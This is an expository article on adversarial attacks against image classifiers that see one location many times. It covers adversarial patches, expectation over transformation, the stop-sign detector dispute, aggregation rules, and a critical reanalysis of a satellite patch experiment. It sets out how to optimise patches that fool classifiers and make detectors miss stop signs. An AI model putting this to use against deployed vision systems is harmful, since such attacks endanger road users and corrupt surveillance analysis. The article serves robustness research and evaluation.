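# Adversarial attacks on classifiers that see the same location repeatedly

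## Repeated observation and the attacker's options

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "crop field". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one. An attacker can often cause a wrong label by altering the image, or the thing it shows, in a way that exploits how the network computes. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, and in most of their experiments they attack one image at a time.

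Many working systems record the same place more than once. A satellite returns to a site every few days, a car's camera films a road sign until the car has passed it, and a camera on a pole records the same junction for years. An attacker then faces a sequence of observations, each one image of the location taken at one time, and the rule the system uses to turn that sequence into a single decision. More observations can help the attacker as well as the defender, because a pattern painted on a roof appears in every image of that roof and gives the attacker more chances.

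### Adversarial examples and patches

An attacker adds a change *r*, called a *perturbation*, to an image *x* so that a classifier *f* will mislabel it. If this works, *x* + *r* is an *adversarial example*. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants *f*(*x* + *r*) to equal a particular label ℓ, while in an *untargeted* attack any wrong label will do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Researchers discovered in 2013 that image-recognition networks have the same weakness.

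In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's label for a photograph by altering each pixel value by only about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They explain that many small changes can add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so individually invisible shifts can produce a large change in the output. Neural networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for this to work.

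A perturbation like that depends on exact control of the pixel values, which an attacker in the street does not have. An attacker who does not need to hide the change can instead use an *adversarial patch*, a visible, localised pattern optimised to mislead a model when it appears in the image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table and photographed it again, VGG16 classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

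Brown and colleagues believe the sticker outweighs the banana because the network has learned to find the most conspicuous item in a photograph. In their view, it learns this because a photograph may contain several things but only one label counts as correct. They think their optimisation produced a pattern more conspicuous to the network than any real object. In line with this, a picture of an actual toaster did much worse as a patch than the optimised pattern.

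The banana result was a *white-box* attack, meaning that the attackers knew the model fully. They had trained the sticker on five networks together, including VGG16. White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST treats it mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. The category also includes the *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker designs around a known defence. An attacker without full knowledge of the model can try a *transfer attack*, which optimises the perturbation on a substitute model in the hope that it also works on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. But when Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a phone app that they had not trained against, it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the image.

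### Satellites, vehicles and fixed cameras

Satellite image sequences are slow and short. The standard research dataset, Functional Map of the World, contains over a million satellite images. Christie, Fendley and colleagues built it for recognising what buildings and land are used for, and describe it in a 2017 paper of the same name. They point out that video may run at 30 images a second, whereas a satellite may need days to image a location again and possibly months to get an unobstructed view. The first and last images of a sequence are on average 3.8 years apart. About a fifth of the sequences contain a single image, and 95% contain ten or fewer, so repeated observation from orbit often means only a handful of images.

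Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, list several things that can change between images of the same location: weather, seasonal vegetation, the way people use the place, light and haze. In one pair of images from Functional Map of the World, one view shows a road with vegetation and the other shows only water, so recognising a flooded road requires both. The position on the ground and the layout of built structures stay the same, and the camera still looks nearly straight down from a roughly constant distance. Making each pixel show the same point on the ground every time still requires a separate alignment step, called *registration*, which Christie and colleagues did not perform.

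Some satellite projects now get a much denser record. In *Detecting Looted Archaeological Sites from Satellite Image Time Series*, Vincent, Saroufim and colleagues assembled monthly images of 675 Afghan sites over eight years, with a median of 94 usable dates out of a possible 96. Images taken this regularly show less detail. Their *ground sample distance*, the width on the ground that one pixel covers, is 3.8 metres, so a patch ten metres across would be less than three pixels wide. Looting pits can be barely visible in these images, while large changes in the vegetation are irrelevant to detecting looting.

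A camera on a vehicle sees a sign for only a few seconds. In that time the sign does not change and the light hardly does, but the viewing distance and angle do. A sign that the camera first picks up at 60 metres is four times as wide in the image at 15 metres and covers sixteen times as many pixels, and the angle shifts as the car draws level. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) note that real driving offers several views of a sign and plenty of context, unlike the individual clipped images on which they compared people with machines. Those images did come from sequences, and the training set of their German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is organised in tracks, each with 30 pictures of one physical sign. However, the benchmark task is to label one picture at a time, so an attack measured on it gets a score per picture, not per sign.

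Unlike a satellite, a fixed camera keeps the same viewpoint and background while objects come and go. *Context R-CNN* (2019) deals with traffic cameras and biologists' camera traps in the wild, where the same bus or animal may reappear days or weeks later in different daylight and weather. These systems are usually detectors, which find and label each object in an image instead of giving the whole image one label, and they benefit from information from earlier images. *Improving Object Detection for Time-Lapse Imagery Using Temporal Features in Wildlife Monitoring* (Jenkins and Franklin, 2024) reports a 24% improvement in average precision on seabird colonies when the detector also receives this information.

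At video speed, consecutive images are nearly identical. Whatever fooled the system in one image is probably still there, at the same size and angle, in the next, so thirty images in a second don't give the system thirty separate chances to get the answer right. Errors that tend to occur together like this are called *correlated failures*. Results can still differ between similar images, though. In an example from Czaja and colleagues, the same patch made a classifier mistake a helipad for an office building in one satellite image but not in the next, even though the two images look very much alike.

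### One lasting change or a new one for every image

Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, divide attacks into physical and digital ones. A physical attacker tampers with the target or the imaging process before the camera records an image, while a digital attacker changes pixel values afterwards.

The most important factor in repeated observation is whether the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each image. Someone who puts a patch on the ground has made a *persistent perturbation*, which appears unchanged in every observation from then on. This attacker needs access to the place, perhaps only once, but not to the system's data. (*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that this independence from the data made printed adversarial examples possible.)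 Knowledge of the model is separate from this access, since the attacker may have a full copy of the classifier or may be guessing from a substitute.

The attack is difficult because the attacker must optimise the patch on one set of images, the *design observations*, and it must then work on *held-out observations* that may not exist yet, such as images taken in next winter's light. *AdvScene* (2026) identifies the central challenge for physical attacks as changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance, along with printing flaws and sensor noise. Even the toaster sticker came with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical perturbations also typically have to be much larger than digital ones to remain effective when photographed.

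An attacker who can alter the image data doesn't face these constraints. They can compute a separate perturbation for each image as it arrives. Such a *per-observation perturbation* can be very faint because it doesn't have to be captured by a camera, and seasonal changes don't affect it. However, the access it requires is harder to get. NIST calls this capability "testing data control", and for a satellite system it would mean gaining access at some point between the sensor and the classifier, for instance to the archive that stores the images. The attacker also has to keep that access for as long as new observations come in, or at least long enough to corrupt as many of them as the decision depends on. NIST already makes this distinction for attacks on video classifiers, where sparse attacks perturb a small number of frames and dense attacks perturb all of them.

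The distinction between digital and physical attacks only partly matches the one between per-observation and persistent perturbations. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) separates digital methods that perturb individual images from universal perturbations, which use a single pattern across many inputs. An attacker with access to the data could use either. A physical attacker can also return to repaint the patch, though another visit adds cost and risk. Experiments in which researchers paste a patch into existing photographs are digital too, but they test a persistent perturbation if the same patch goes into every image of a location. Brown and colleagues tested the toaster sticker both digitally and physically. They inserted it at random places in hundreds of images to measure its success rates, and printed it for the test on a table.

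### Two success rates

Operators combine observations mainly because it improves accuracy when nobody is attacking the system. On Functional Map of the World, Christie and colleagues achieved an F1 score of 0.618 with single images and 0.678 when they summed the probabilities from the same kind of network over all images of a location. (F1 penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1.) Attacks on a system that combines observations have two distinct success rates. The *per-observation success rate* is the share of single images on which the attack works. The *sequence-level success rate* is the share of locations for which the system's final decision is the one the attacker wanted.

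Take a helipad with five observations. The attacker wants the label "park" and gets it on three of the five images, a per-observation rate of 60%. Whether the system is fooled depends on its *aggregation rule*, the rule that turns several observations or predictions into one decision:

- If the majority decides, "park" wins by three to two. Vincent and colleagues use a vote of this sort for their single-image methods, taking the most frequent label among a site's twelve images from 2023. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) applies majority voting to a different question, whether the current image is an attack at all.
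- If the system adds up probabilities, the margins matter. Say the three fooled images give "park" 0.55 and "helipad" 0.45, while the other two give "helipad" 0.95 and "park" 0.05. The totals are 1.75 for "park" and 3.25 for "helipad", and the attack fails.
- If the system changes a label only when all five images agree, the attack fails as well. If one image is enough to trigger the response the attacker wants, two of the three successes were superfluous.

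The result of the vote also depends on whether the wrong labels match. If the attack had been untargeted and had produced three different wrong labels, "helipad" would have won with two images out of five.

Averages over many locations also don't show how the attack's successes are distributed among them. If an attack produces the attacker's label on 30 of 50 images, with five images from each of ten locations, the per-observation rate is again 60% however those 30 images are distributed. The table gives the number of locations, out of ten, at which the final decision is the attacker's label.

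| Where the 30 fooled images fall | Majority decides | All five must agree | One image is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at every location | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Five at six locations, none at the other four | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Five at four locations, two at five, none at one | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Under the majority rule alone, a patch with a per-image rate of 60% can have a sequence-level rate anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on how its failures are distributed across the locations. That distribution can't be determined from the per-image rate.

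## Designing one perturbation for many observations

An attacker with a single image solves a fairly simple optimisation problem. Czaja and colleagues give its original form, which looks for the smallest perturbation *r* that produces the target label ℓ:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = ℓ, with every pixel value of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the length of *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The condition *f*(*x* + *r*) = ℓ is either met or not, so the attacker can't use it to decide which way to change *r*. Attackers often minimise *c*‖*r*‖₂ + *J*(*x* + *r*, ℓ, θ) instead, where θ stands for the network's fixed weights and *c* sets how strongly the attacker prefers a small change. The loss *J* is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to ℓ. This loss is 4.6 when the probability is 1% and 0.1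 when it is 90%. An attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient of *J*, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the loss, and adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The smallest change that flips the label on one image tends to fail on the next, because it stops just past the point where the label flips and depends on the exact pixel values of *x*. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that the classifier Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". In an image 300 pixels wide, that moves the edges by about a third of a pixel, and two satellite images of the same site rarely line up that closely.

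### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera makes such attacks largely harmless. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped out 100 signs and perturbed each with three single-image methods aimed at the detector YOLO. They then printed the clean and perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For a sheet that small, this is like seeing a real sign from a few metres away.

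At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and between 29% and 57% of the perturbed ones, depending on the method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and between 27% and 33% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbations no longer helped the attacker, though this comparison is weak because YOLO missed most of the clean signs too. When signs were perturbed to fool a traffic-sign classifier instead, one method worked better from further away, with the detection rate falling from 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a coarser pattern and conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance.

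Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera recording two frames a second. YOLO mistook one perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They expected a simple majority vote over the frames to correct such errors. They left open whether anyone could construct a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions.

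Athalye replied on 17 July, about a week later, in the post with the tabby cat, which the AI company OpenAI published. The post accepts that ordinary perturbations fail when the view changes, but argues that an attacker can plan for those changes. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe the method, which they call *expectation over transformation* (EOT):

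maximise E[log *P*(ℓ | *t*(*x* + *r*))] over transformations *t* drawn from *T*, with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

*P* is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label, *T* is a distribution of simulated transformations, such as random zooms, rotations and shifts in brightness, and E is the average over that distribution. The attacker can't try every transformation, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few random transformations at each step give a usable estimate.

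Athalye and Sutskever compared three ways of perturbing a photo of a tabby cat so that a classifier would label it "oil filter" at any zoom level from 1 to 5, with ε set to 0.05. The ordinary single-image method worked only at zoom 1. Optimising for zooms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those levels but failed between them. Only EOT, which drew zoom levels at random from the whole range, worked reliably throughout.

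By 2018 Athalye had expanded *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok. They perturbed 1,000 images, and on average the classifier gave the attacker's label to 96.4% of the randomly transformed copies. The average was 83.4% for 200 simulated three-dimensional objects. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier usually labelled "rifle" from many angles. Their simulated views for the printed objects covered every rotation but only camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The turtle is therefore poor evidence that an attack would work on a car approaching from far away. The method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution of transformations, and a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation.

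Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that simulated transformations alone can miss physical effects. They averaged the loss over real photographs of a road sign at different distances, angles and light levels, along with synthetic variations. An alignment function rotated and scaled the perturbation to match the sign in each image. The resulting black and white stickers on a stop sign made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

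In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues objected that a car has to find a sign before it can classify it, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each frame to the sign. They reported that Eykholt and colleagues' signs did not fool two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, built a pattern by minimising Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over 60 frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. When they pasted the pattern into 25 frames from five other videos, the detector found no stop signs. But the pattern was large and obvious, and its printed version fooled the detector only occasionally. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extends the method of Eykholt and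 colleagues to detectors, using posters and stickers that make a detector ignore a real stop sign at varying distances and angles.

A perturbation designed for one view rarely survives a change of view, as the sceptics argued, but one designed for many views can. In the reconstructed scenes of *AdvScene*, a patch designed from one view without expectation over transformation (EOT) had almost no effect from other views. Most of the improvement from EOT came from simulating geometric changes such as perspective, rotation and scale, while simulating only blur, noise and compression achieved almost nothing. Simulation can also greatly overestimate an attack's success. At distances under a metre and angles beyond 45 degrees, pasting a flat, transformed patch into the image predicted a success rate of about 60%, but the rate in photographs of the printed patch was 0.19%.

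### Adding up the loss over real observations

A satellite attacker can use real images of the site from different dates. Czaja and colleagues treat these images as samples of the conditions the patch will meet. For *m* design observations, their objective is:

minimise over *r*: Σᵢ *J*(*tᵢ*(*xᵢ*) ⊕ *tᵢ*(*r*), ℓ, θ) + λ Σᵢ *d*(*tᵢ*(*xᵢ*) ⊕ *tᵢ*(*r*))

Both sums run from *i* = 1 to *m*, and all pixel values must again lie between 0 and 1. The symbols mean the following:

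- *r* is now the patch itself, an opaque square of *n* × *n* elements with one colour each. The attacker fixes its size in metres.
- *xᵢ* is the physical scene on date *i*, and *tᵢ* is the process that turns it into an image. The attacker has no access to a full model of the scene, only to the observation *tᵢ*(*xᵢ*).
- *tᵢ*(*r*) is the patch as it would appear in that observation. Czaja and colleagues approximate this by rescaling the patch according to the image's ground sample distance.
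- ⊕ means "overlaid with". Each pixel shows either the patch or the scene, so the patch replaces what it covers instead of adding to it.
- *J*, ℓ and θ are the loss, the target label and the fixed network weights, as before. The target is the same in every observation.
- *d* is a penalty for visibility and λ is its weight. One part of *d* grows as the patch looks less like the ground it covers. The other grows as it departs from strong edges in the scene, such as the outline of a roof. Czaja and colleagues gave these parts weights of 0.001 and 0.1.

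Suppose the patch has 100 × 100 elements, each half a metre wide, and the attacker has two design observations with ground sample distances of one and two metres. The patch is 50 metres wide, so the attacker scales it to 50 pixels across for the first image and 25 for the second, and pastes it into the centre of each. The classifier gives the target label, "hospital", a probability of 80% in the first image and 2% in the second. The losses are 0.22 and 3.91.

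The attacker next computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the pixels. Only the pixels that show the patch matter, because the attacker can't change the rest of the scene. The attacker carries the gradients for these pixels back through the rescaling to the patch elements. One pixel covers four elements in the first image and sixteen in the second. Both sets of gradients now refer to the same 10,000 elements, so they can be added together with the gradient of the penalty. The attacker then shifts every colour slightly in the direction that lowers the sum of the losses and the penalty, and repeats the process with the new patch. Czaja and colleagues ran this for 1,000 passes with two step sizes, which took about ten minutes per attack.

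Cross-entropy gives the most weight to observations where the attack is still failing. Its derivative with respect to the network's raw score for the target label is *p* − 1, where *p* is the label's probability, so at the raw score the second image counts almost five times as much as the first (0.98 against 0.20). This can hurt an attacker who needs to fool only three observations out of five to win a vote, because a fourth that the patch can't fool still adds a large loss and can pull the patch away from a solution that works on the other three. Focusing entirely on the worst case doesn't seem to help either. In their December 2017 experiments, Lu and colleagues tried minimising the highest stop-sign score instead of the mean, and the mean gave slightly better results.

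The objective resembles EOT, but EOT uses the same *x* in every term and changes only the view. In the satellite objective, the scene *xᵢ* changes between dates. A field may be green in one image and bare soil in the next, and no zoom, rotation or change of brightness turns the first image into the second. The classifier may rely on different features to recognise the field each time, and one patch has to overcome all of them. Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs, but their subject was stop signs, which look much the same all year.

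Real observations already include these changes, so the attacker doesn't have to model them, but few observations are usually available. EOT can draw new views at every step, whereas Czaja and colleagues used at most four design observations. A perturbation fitted to a few conditions can fail between them, as with the cat image that was classified as an oil filter at exactly five zoom levels. Even so, using four design observations instead of one nearly tripled the targeted success rate in the satellite tests. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by applying random shifts and changes of scale to each real image.

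### A worked example with three observations

In a simple example, a linear classifier sees an image of three pixels in a row. It multiplies their values by 2, −1 and 2, adds the results, and outputs the target label if the total is high enough. The attacker's patch adds *a* and *b* to two neighbouring pixels instead of replacing them, which keeps the arithmetic short. The attack works if the patch raises the total enough to overcome the scene's evidence for the correct label.

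In the first observation, the patch falls on the left and middle pixels, so it adds 2*a* − *b*, and the attacker needs at least 5. In the second, it falls on the same pixels, but haze halves its contrast, so it adds only *a* − *b*/2. The attacker needs only 2 this time, because the ground is now bare and the evidence for the correct label is weaker. In the third, the registration is off by one pixel, so the patch falls on the middle and right pixels and adds −*a* + 2*b*. The attacker again needs 2.

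The smallest patch that works on the first observation is (2, −1), with a length of √5, or about 2.2. The smallest patch that works on all three is (4, 3), with a length of 5.

| Observation | Increase needed | Patch designed for the first: (2, −1) | Patch designed for all three: (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5, works | 5, works |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5, works | 2.5, works |
| 3 | 2 | −4, fails | 2, works |

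The patch designed for the first observation strengthens the correct label on the third. The joint patch avoids this because its second element raises the total in the third observation, where its weight is 2, though it lowers the total in the first, where its weight is −1. The first element has to be larger to compensate, and the joint patch is more than twice as strong as the one designed for the first observation alone.

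Some conflicts have no solution. If the third observation had reversed both weights of the first, so that the patch added −2*a* + *b*, every gain on one would have been an equal loss on the other. With only two adjustable values, the attacker has little room to avoid such conflicts. But a colour patch of 100 × 100 elements has 30,000 adjustable values, while four observations impose four conditions. For a linear classifier, a solution exists unless the conditions conflict as directly as the reversed weights do, although it may need colours outside the permitted range.

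### How many images one pattern can satisfy

Neural networks also give the attacker a lot of freedom in choosing a perturbation. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) tackled a harder problem than a satellite attacker faces, looking for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign each of *n* different images its own randomly chosen label. Fort minimised the average cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions and these target labels. The classifier was ResNet50, which distinguishes 1,000 labels, and the images were 224 pixels square. After 200 steps, one perturbation worked on every image in batches of up to about 160.

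Fort explains this with a rough count. Suppose a random perturbation has a 1/*C* chance of moving one image to its target label, where *C* is the number of labels. For *n* unrelated images the chance is (1/*C*)ⁿ, so a solution needs something like *C*ⁿ distinct regions of confident labels around each image. With 1,000 labels and 100 images, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions. By the same count, four observations with the satellite dataset's 63 labels would need only about 16 million.

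Observations of one site are related, which probably makes the satellite attacker's task even easier. Fort also took 64 copies of one image, added faint noise to each, and found that no single perturbation could make the classifier give them 64 different labels, because the copies behaved like one image. That similarity helps an attacker who wants the same label every time.

However, Fort's perturbation is digital and covers the whole image. It changes the same pixels every time, by more than the usual limit in this research. A patch on the ground covers a small part of the image, and its position and scale vary between observations. Covering less area can greatly weaken an attack. When Lu and colleagues restricted their December patterns to part of a stop sign, the attack worked only occasionally, and restricted patterns on faces did not work at all.

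Fort also measured success on the same images used to design the perturbation, whereas a persistent patch has to work on observations that were not used to design it. Lu and colleagues tested this with videos of a face. They designed a faint pattern on 60 frames, and a face detector missed the face in all of them. But the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 frames from a video they had not used for the design. With a much stronger pattern, it found the face in only one of those 20 frames.

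They suspect that a faint pattern works by adding up many tiny effects, so a change of view disturbs the sum. A bold pattern may instead contain shapes that the network recognises, which survive better. A test with a simple filter fits this explanation. When they halved the resolution of the images and then restored the original size, Faster R-CNN again found all ten stop signs with faint single-image perturbations, but only 8 of 110 signs with one of the bold patterns designed on many frames.

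## The satellite experiment with one and four observations

Czaja and colleagues put one patch into several satellite images of the same site, taken on different dates, and counted how many the classifier then got wrong. This still appears to be the only published test of a persistent patch against a satellite classifier. As far as they knew, nobody had studied adversarial examples in visible-light satellite images before. When Lu and colleagues tested their patterns on videos of a face, they kept the frames used for the design apart from the frames used for the test. Czaja and colleagues did not clearly separate their images this way, which makes their results harder to interpret. They released the work in May 2018 as a preliminary analysis and published a four-page version later that year at a conference on geographic information systems.

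### The sites and the classifier

The images came from the validation part of Functional Map of the World, about 53,000 images of 12,000 scenes. The median sequence there has only three images, and Czaja and colleagues wanted longer ones. They kept an image only if it met all of these conditions:

- The classifier labelled it correctly before any attack.
- The satellite was looking less than 30 degrees away from straight down.
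- Clouds hid less than 20% of it.
- The sun stood at least 60 degrees above the horizon.

Only 66 sequences, about one scene in 180, had eight or more such images. Since the classifier had labelled every image correctly before the attack, any new error came from the patch.

The condition on the sun also removes much seasonal change. The sun never climbs to 60 degrees at latitudes above about 53 degrees. In Paris it does so only from mid-May to late July, and in Madrid only from mid-April to late August. The experiment therefore contains no winter images from outside the tropics and their margins. Czaja and colleagues introduced the condition to avoid extreme differences in light, but it probably also made the attack easier. Some seasonal change remains, because crops ripen within a summer, tropical fields have wet and dry seasons, and images of one site may be years apart.

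The cloud condition may not guarantee a clear view of each site. According to Christie and colleagues, the dataset's cloud figure describes the whole strip the satellite recorded, not the small crop around the site. If Czaja and colleagues relied on that figure, a cloud could cover the site even when the strip was mostly clear. This probably matters little, because Christie and colleagues had already used a separate network to remove cloudy crops from the dataset.

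Czaja and colleagues attacked CNN-I, one of the classifiers that Christie and colleagues released with the dataset. It is a DenseNet, a standard image-recognition network, which Christie's team trained further on satellite images. Christie's team summed its probabilities over all images of a site, whereas Czaja's team ran it on each image separately and counted errors per image. Czaja's team justified using CNN-I on the grounds that it performs about as well as networks that read the images as a sequence. That is true of the summed version, whose F1 score is 0.006 below that of the comparable sequence network, but not of the single-image version they used.

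Christie and colleagues trained CNN-I on the validation images as well as the training images, so if Czaja and colleagues attacked the released network, they used images it had been trained on. Networks are usually more confident about such images, which would make them somewhat harder to attack than new ones. Nobody has measured the size of this effect here.

### The attacks and their results

Czaja and colleagues tried patches 30, 40 and 50 metres across, made of elements half a metre wide. The largest covers 2,500 square metres, about a third of a football pitch. The dataset's images are not aligned with one another, so each patch fell on a slightly different part of the site from one image to the next.

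The experiment used four target labels, "crop field", "hospital", "office building" and "park", chosen before the attacks were run to include both urban and rural scenes. Trying all four on every site takes up to 264 attacks for each row of the results, or almost two days of computing at ten minutes an attack. CNN-I performs poorly on two of these labels even without an attack. Its F1 score is 0.198 for "office building", the lowest of any category, and 0.387 for "hospital". Scores this low can mean that the network assigns the label too often or too rarely, so these targets could be unusually easy or unusually hard to reach.

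The attacker had full knowledge of the network and designed each patch using either the first image of a sequence or the first four. The table shows the share of images with each outcome. The column for other wrong labels is total error minus targeted success.

| Patch width | Elements | Design observations | Attacker's label | Other wrong label | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 60 × 60 | 1 | 11.9% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
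| 40 m | 80 × 80 | 1 | 15.5% | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 100 × 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 31.6% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 60 × 60 | 4 | 31.3% | 20.4% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 80 × 80 | 4 | 44.5% | 17.0% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 100 × 100 | 4 | 53.1% | 14.2% | 67.3% |

Using four design observations instead of one multiplied targeted success by 2.6 to 2.9, but total error by only 1.3 to 1.4. Most errors with one design observation were labels other than the attacker's target, compared with only about a fifth of the errors caused by the largest patch with four. So the extra images mainly made the errors more consistent, which an attacker needs if the system later combines its observations.

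Sixty-six sites is a small sample, and images of the same site tend to give the same result. If each site counted as a single trial, the margin of error on the 53.1% would be about 12 points either way, far smaller than the gap between 19.2% and 53.1%. With one design observation, the differences between patch sizes are under 4 points each. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the larger patch did better every time, and all the patches were tested on the same sites.

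### Why the number of pixels matters

Before classification, a program crops each image to the labelled object and its surroundings and resizes the crop to 229 pixels square. A patch with a fixed width in metres therefore covers different numbers of pixels at different sites. In a scene 200 metres across, a 50-metre patch is 57 pixels wide and covers about 6% of the image. In a scene one kilometre across, it is 11 pixels wide and covers about 0.25%. The attacker chooses a colour for each of the patch's 10,000 elements, but in the larger scene these shrink to about 130 pixels, each the average of about 76 elements, so most of the pattern is lost.

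Czaja and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the patch covered more pixels. With the largest patch and four design observations, attacks often failed on stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks, which tend to fill large scenes. These failures might be due to the kind of place rather than the size of the scene. A stadium, for example, might be harder to attack because its shape is distinctive. CNN-I has a high F1 score for stadiums (0.825) but only 0.615 for shopping malls, so distinctiveness is unlikely to explain all of the failures.

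Changing the patch size at the same sites is a cleaner test. Increasing it from 30 to 50 metres multiplied the patch's area by 2.8 and targeted success by 1.6 with one design observation and 1.7 with four. But a larger patch also hides more of the site. Even the smallest patch would completely cover a detached house, one of the dataset's categories, and with the house hidden, the classifier may well get the label wrong whatever the patch looks like.

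Czaja and colleagues did not report a control with a blank or randomly coloured patch of the same size, which would have shown how many errors come from hiding the site. Brown and colleagues had at least compared their toaster sticker with a picture of a real toaster. The missing control mostly affects the figures for total error, since an unknown part of the 38.1% for the smallest patch may come simply from covering 900 square metres of the scene. It matters less for targeted success, because a grey square would rarely produce one particular label out of 63, although a green one might sometimes pass for a park or a field. Hiding the site also can't explain the improvement from one design observation to four, since both patches hide the same area.

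### How well the patch works on new dates

For a patch on the ground, only success on held-out observations counts. Czaja and colleagues measured success across the entire sequence and do not say that they left out the design observations. If they included them, the results combine two different rates:

*T* = *wD* + (1 − *w*)*H*

*T* is the success rate in the table, *D* is the rate on design observations, *H* is the rate on held-out observations, and *w* is the share of the sequence used for the design. In a sequence of eight images, *w* is 12.5% with one design observation and 50% with four.

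If every sequence had eight images and the 50-metre patch worked on all of its design observations, *H* would be (19.2 − 12.5) / 87.5, or about 8%, with one design observation and (53.1 − 50) / 50, or about 6%, with four. The four-image patch would then be no better on new dates than the one-image patch, and the whole improvement in the table would come from counting three more images that the attacker had optimised for.

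These figures are calculated on the assumption that each patch worked on all its design observations, which probably makes the held-out rates too low. If the smaller patches had worked on all four design observations out of eight, they would have scored at least 50%, but they scored 31.3% and 44.5%. So if the design observations count towards the score and the sequences are this short, those patches must have failed on some of the images used to design them. This seems to have happened with the helipad that the classifier mistook for an office building, which was the first image of its sequence. Czaja and colleagues wanted a different label. If the 50-metre patch worked on only 80% of its design observations, its held-out rate would be about 11% with one design observation and 26% with four.

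The result also depends heavily on sequence length. Czaja and colleagues give the minimum, eight images, but not the average. The next table changes only the length and keeps the assumption that the 50-metre patch always worked on its design observations.

| Images per sequence | Held-out success, one design observation | Held-out success, four design observations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 6% |
| 9 | 9% | 16% |
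| 10 | 10% | 22% |
| 12 | 12% | 30% |

One more image per sequence is enough to put the four-image patch ahead. If Czaja and colleagues did leave out the design observations, the held-out rates are the published ones, 19.2% and 53.1%. The held-out rate for the patch designed on four images could be anywhere from 6% to 53%, given what they report. The extra design observations probably helped somewhat on new dates, but the published results can't establish this. Separate success rates for the first four images and the rest would settle the question without any new attacks.

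Czaja and colleagues tested their patches only in simulation, and they say that physical tests are needed. The simulation never changes the patch's colours, so the patch looks equally bright and clear in haze and in sunshine. It also treats the site as flat, with no shadows falling across the patch or buildings hiding part of it. These simplifications probably make the attack easier.

### Later work on satellite classifiers

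Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, although researchers still cite it, for example in *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to AI analysis of satellite images. Czaja and colleagues suggested several extensions, including attackers who know less about the network, several patches at one site, and classifiers that use the order of the images. Later researchers have studied attackers with less knowledge, but with one image at a time.

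*Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) presents a transfer attack on scene classifiers that uses the small network ResNet18 as the substitute model. Mei and colleagues used AID, a dataset of 10,000 images from Google Earth, to test many classifiers under white-box attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. Under one of these attacks, every classifier's accuracy fell below 0.05%. Christie and colleagues note that such datasets don't include views of the same place over time, so experiments on AID alone can't test repeated observation.

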